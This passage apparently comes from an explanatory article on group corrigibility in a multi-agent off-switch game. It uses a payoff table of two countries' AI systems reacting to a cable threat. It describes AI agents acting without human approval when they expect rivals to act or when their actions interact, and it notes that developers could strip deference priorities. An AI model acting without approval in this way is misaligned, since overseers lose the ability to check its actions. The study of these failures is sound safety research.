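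As in the original off-switch game, each agent can act at once, wait for human approval or switch itself off. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a Nash equilibrium for all the agents to wait, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. Second, in every other equilibrium, each agent must like waiting at least as much as its alternatives.

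The main example involves two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each cell in this table shows the payoff to system 1, followed by the payoff to system 2.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| System 1 is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 prefers waiting (5) to acting (4), so it is individually corrigible. The same is true of system 2 if system 1 is off. When both are on, both waiting is an equilibrium and gives the best result, 6 for each country. But both acting is also an equilibrium, because a system that waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3. The pair is therefore not corrigible as a group.

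The systems' expectations of each other determine which equilibrium they reach. If system 1 expects system 2 to act with probability p and to wait otherwise, acting is worth 4 − p and waiting is worth 6 − 4p. System 1 therefore acts if p is more than two thirds. Developers who teach their systems to assume that a rival will act could make both systems act, even though both countries would prefer them to wait.

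Individually corrigible agents can fail to be corrigible as a group even when they aren't competing. Agrawal and colleagues also study agents that get the same payoff as each other and the human, but are uncertain what that payoff will be. If the combined effect of their actions is the sum of the separate effects, any number of individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group, because each agent's reason to wait doesn't depend on what the others do.

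A small departure from this sum can change the result. In one of their examples, an agent prefers to wait if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and +0.5. It expects +0.4, so it waits when no other agent is acting. But if another agent is already acting and the two actions together add an extra 0.15, the first agent expects its action to add 0.55, so it acts without approval.

These failures depend on how the human makes decisions. In the shared-payoff model, waiting would never be worse than acting if the agents knew all the payoffs and the human was perfectly rational. The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same time, don't communicate and have fixed beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication could help agents coordinate on waiting but also give them new ways to manipulate each other.

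The result applies to agents that wait only when they expect to benefit from waiting. An agent like Nayebi's assistant, whose score for deference outweighs everything else, would wait regardless of what the other agents did. But in the cable example, a country that was sure its rival's system would act could raise its own payoff from 2 to 3 by removing that priority from its own system.
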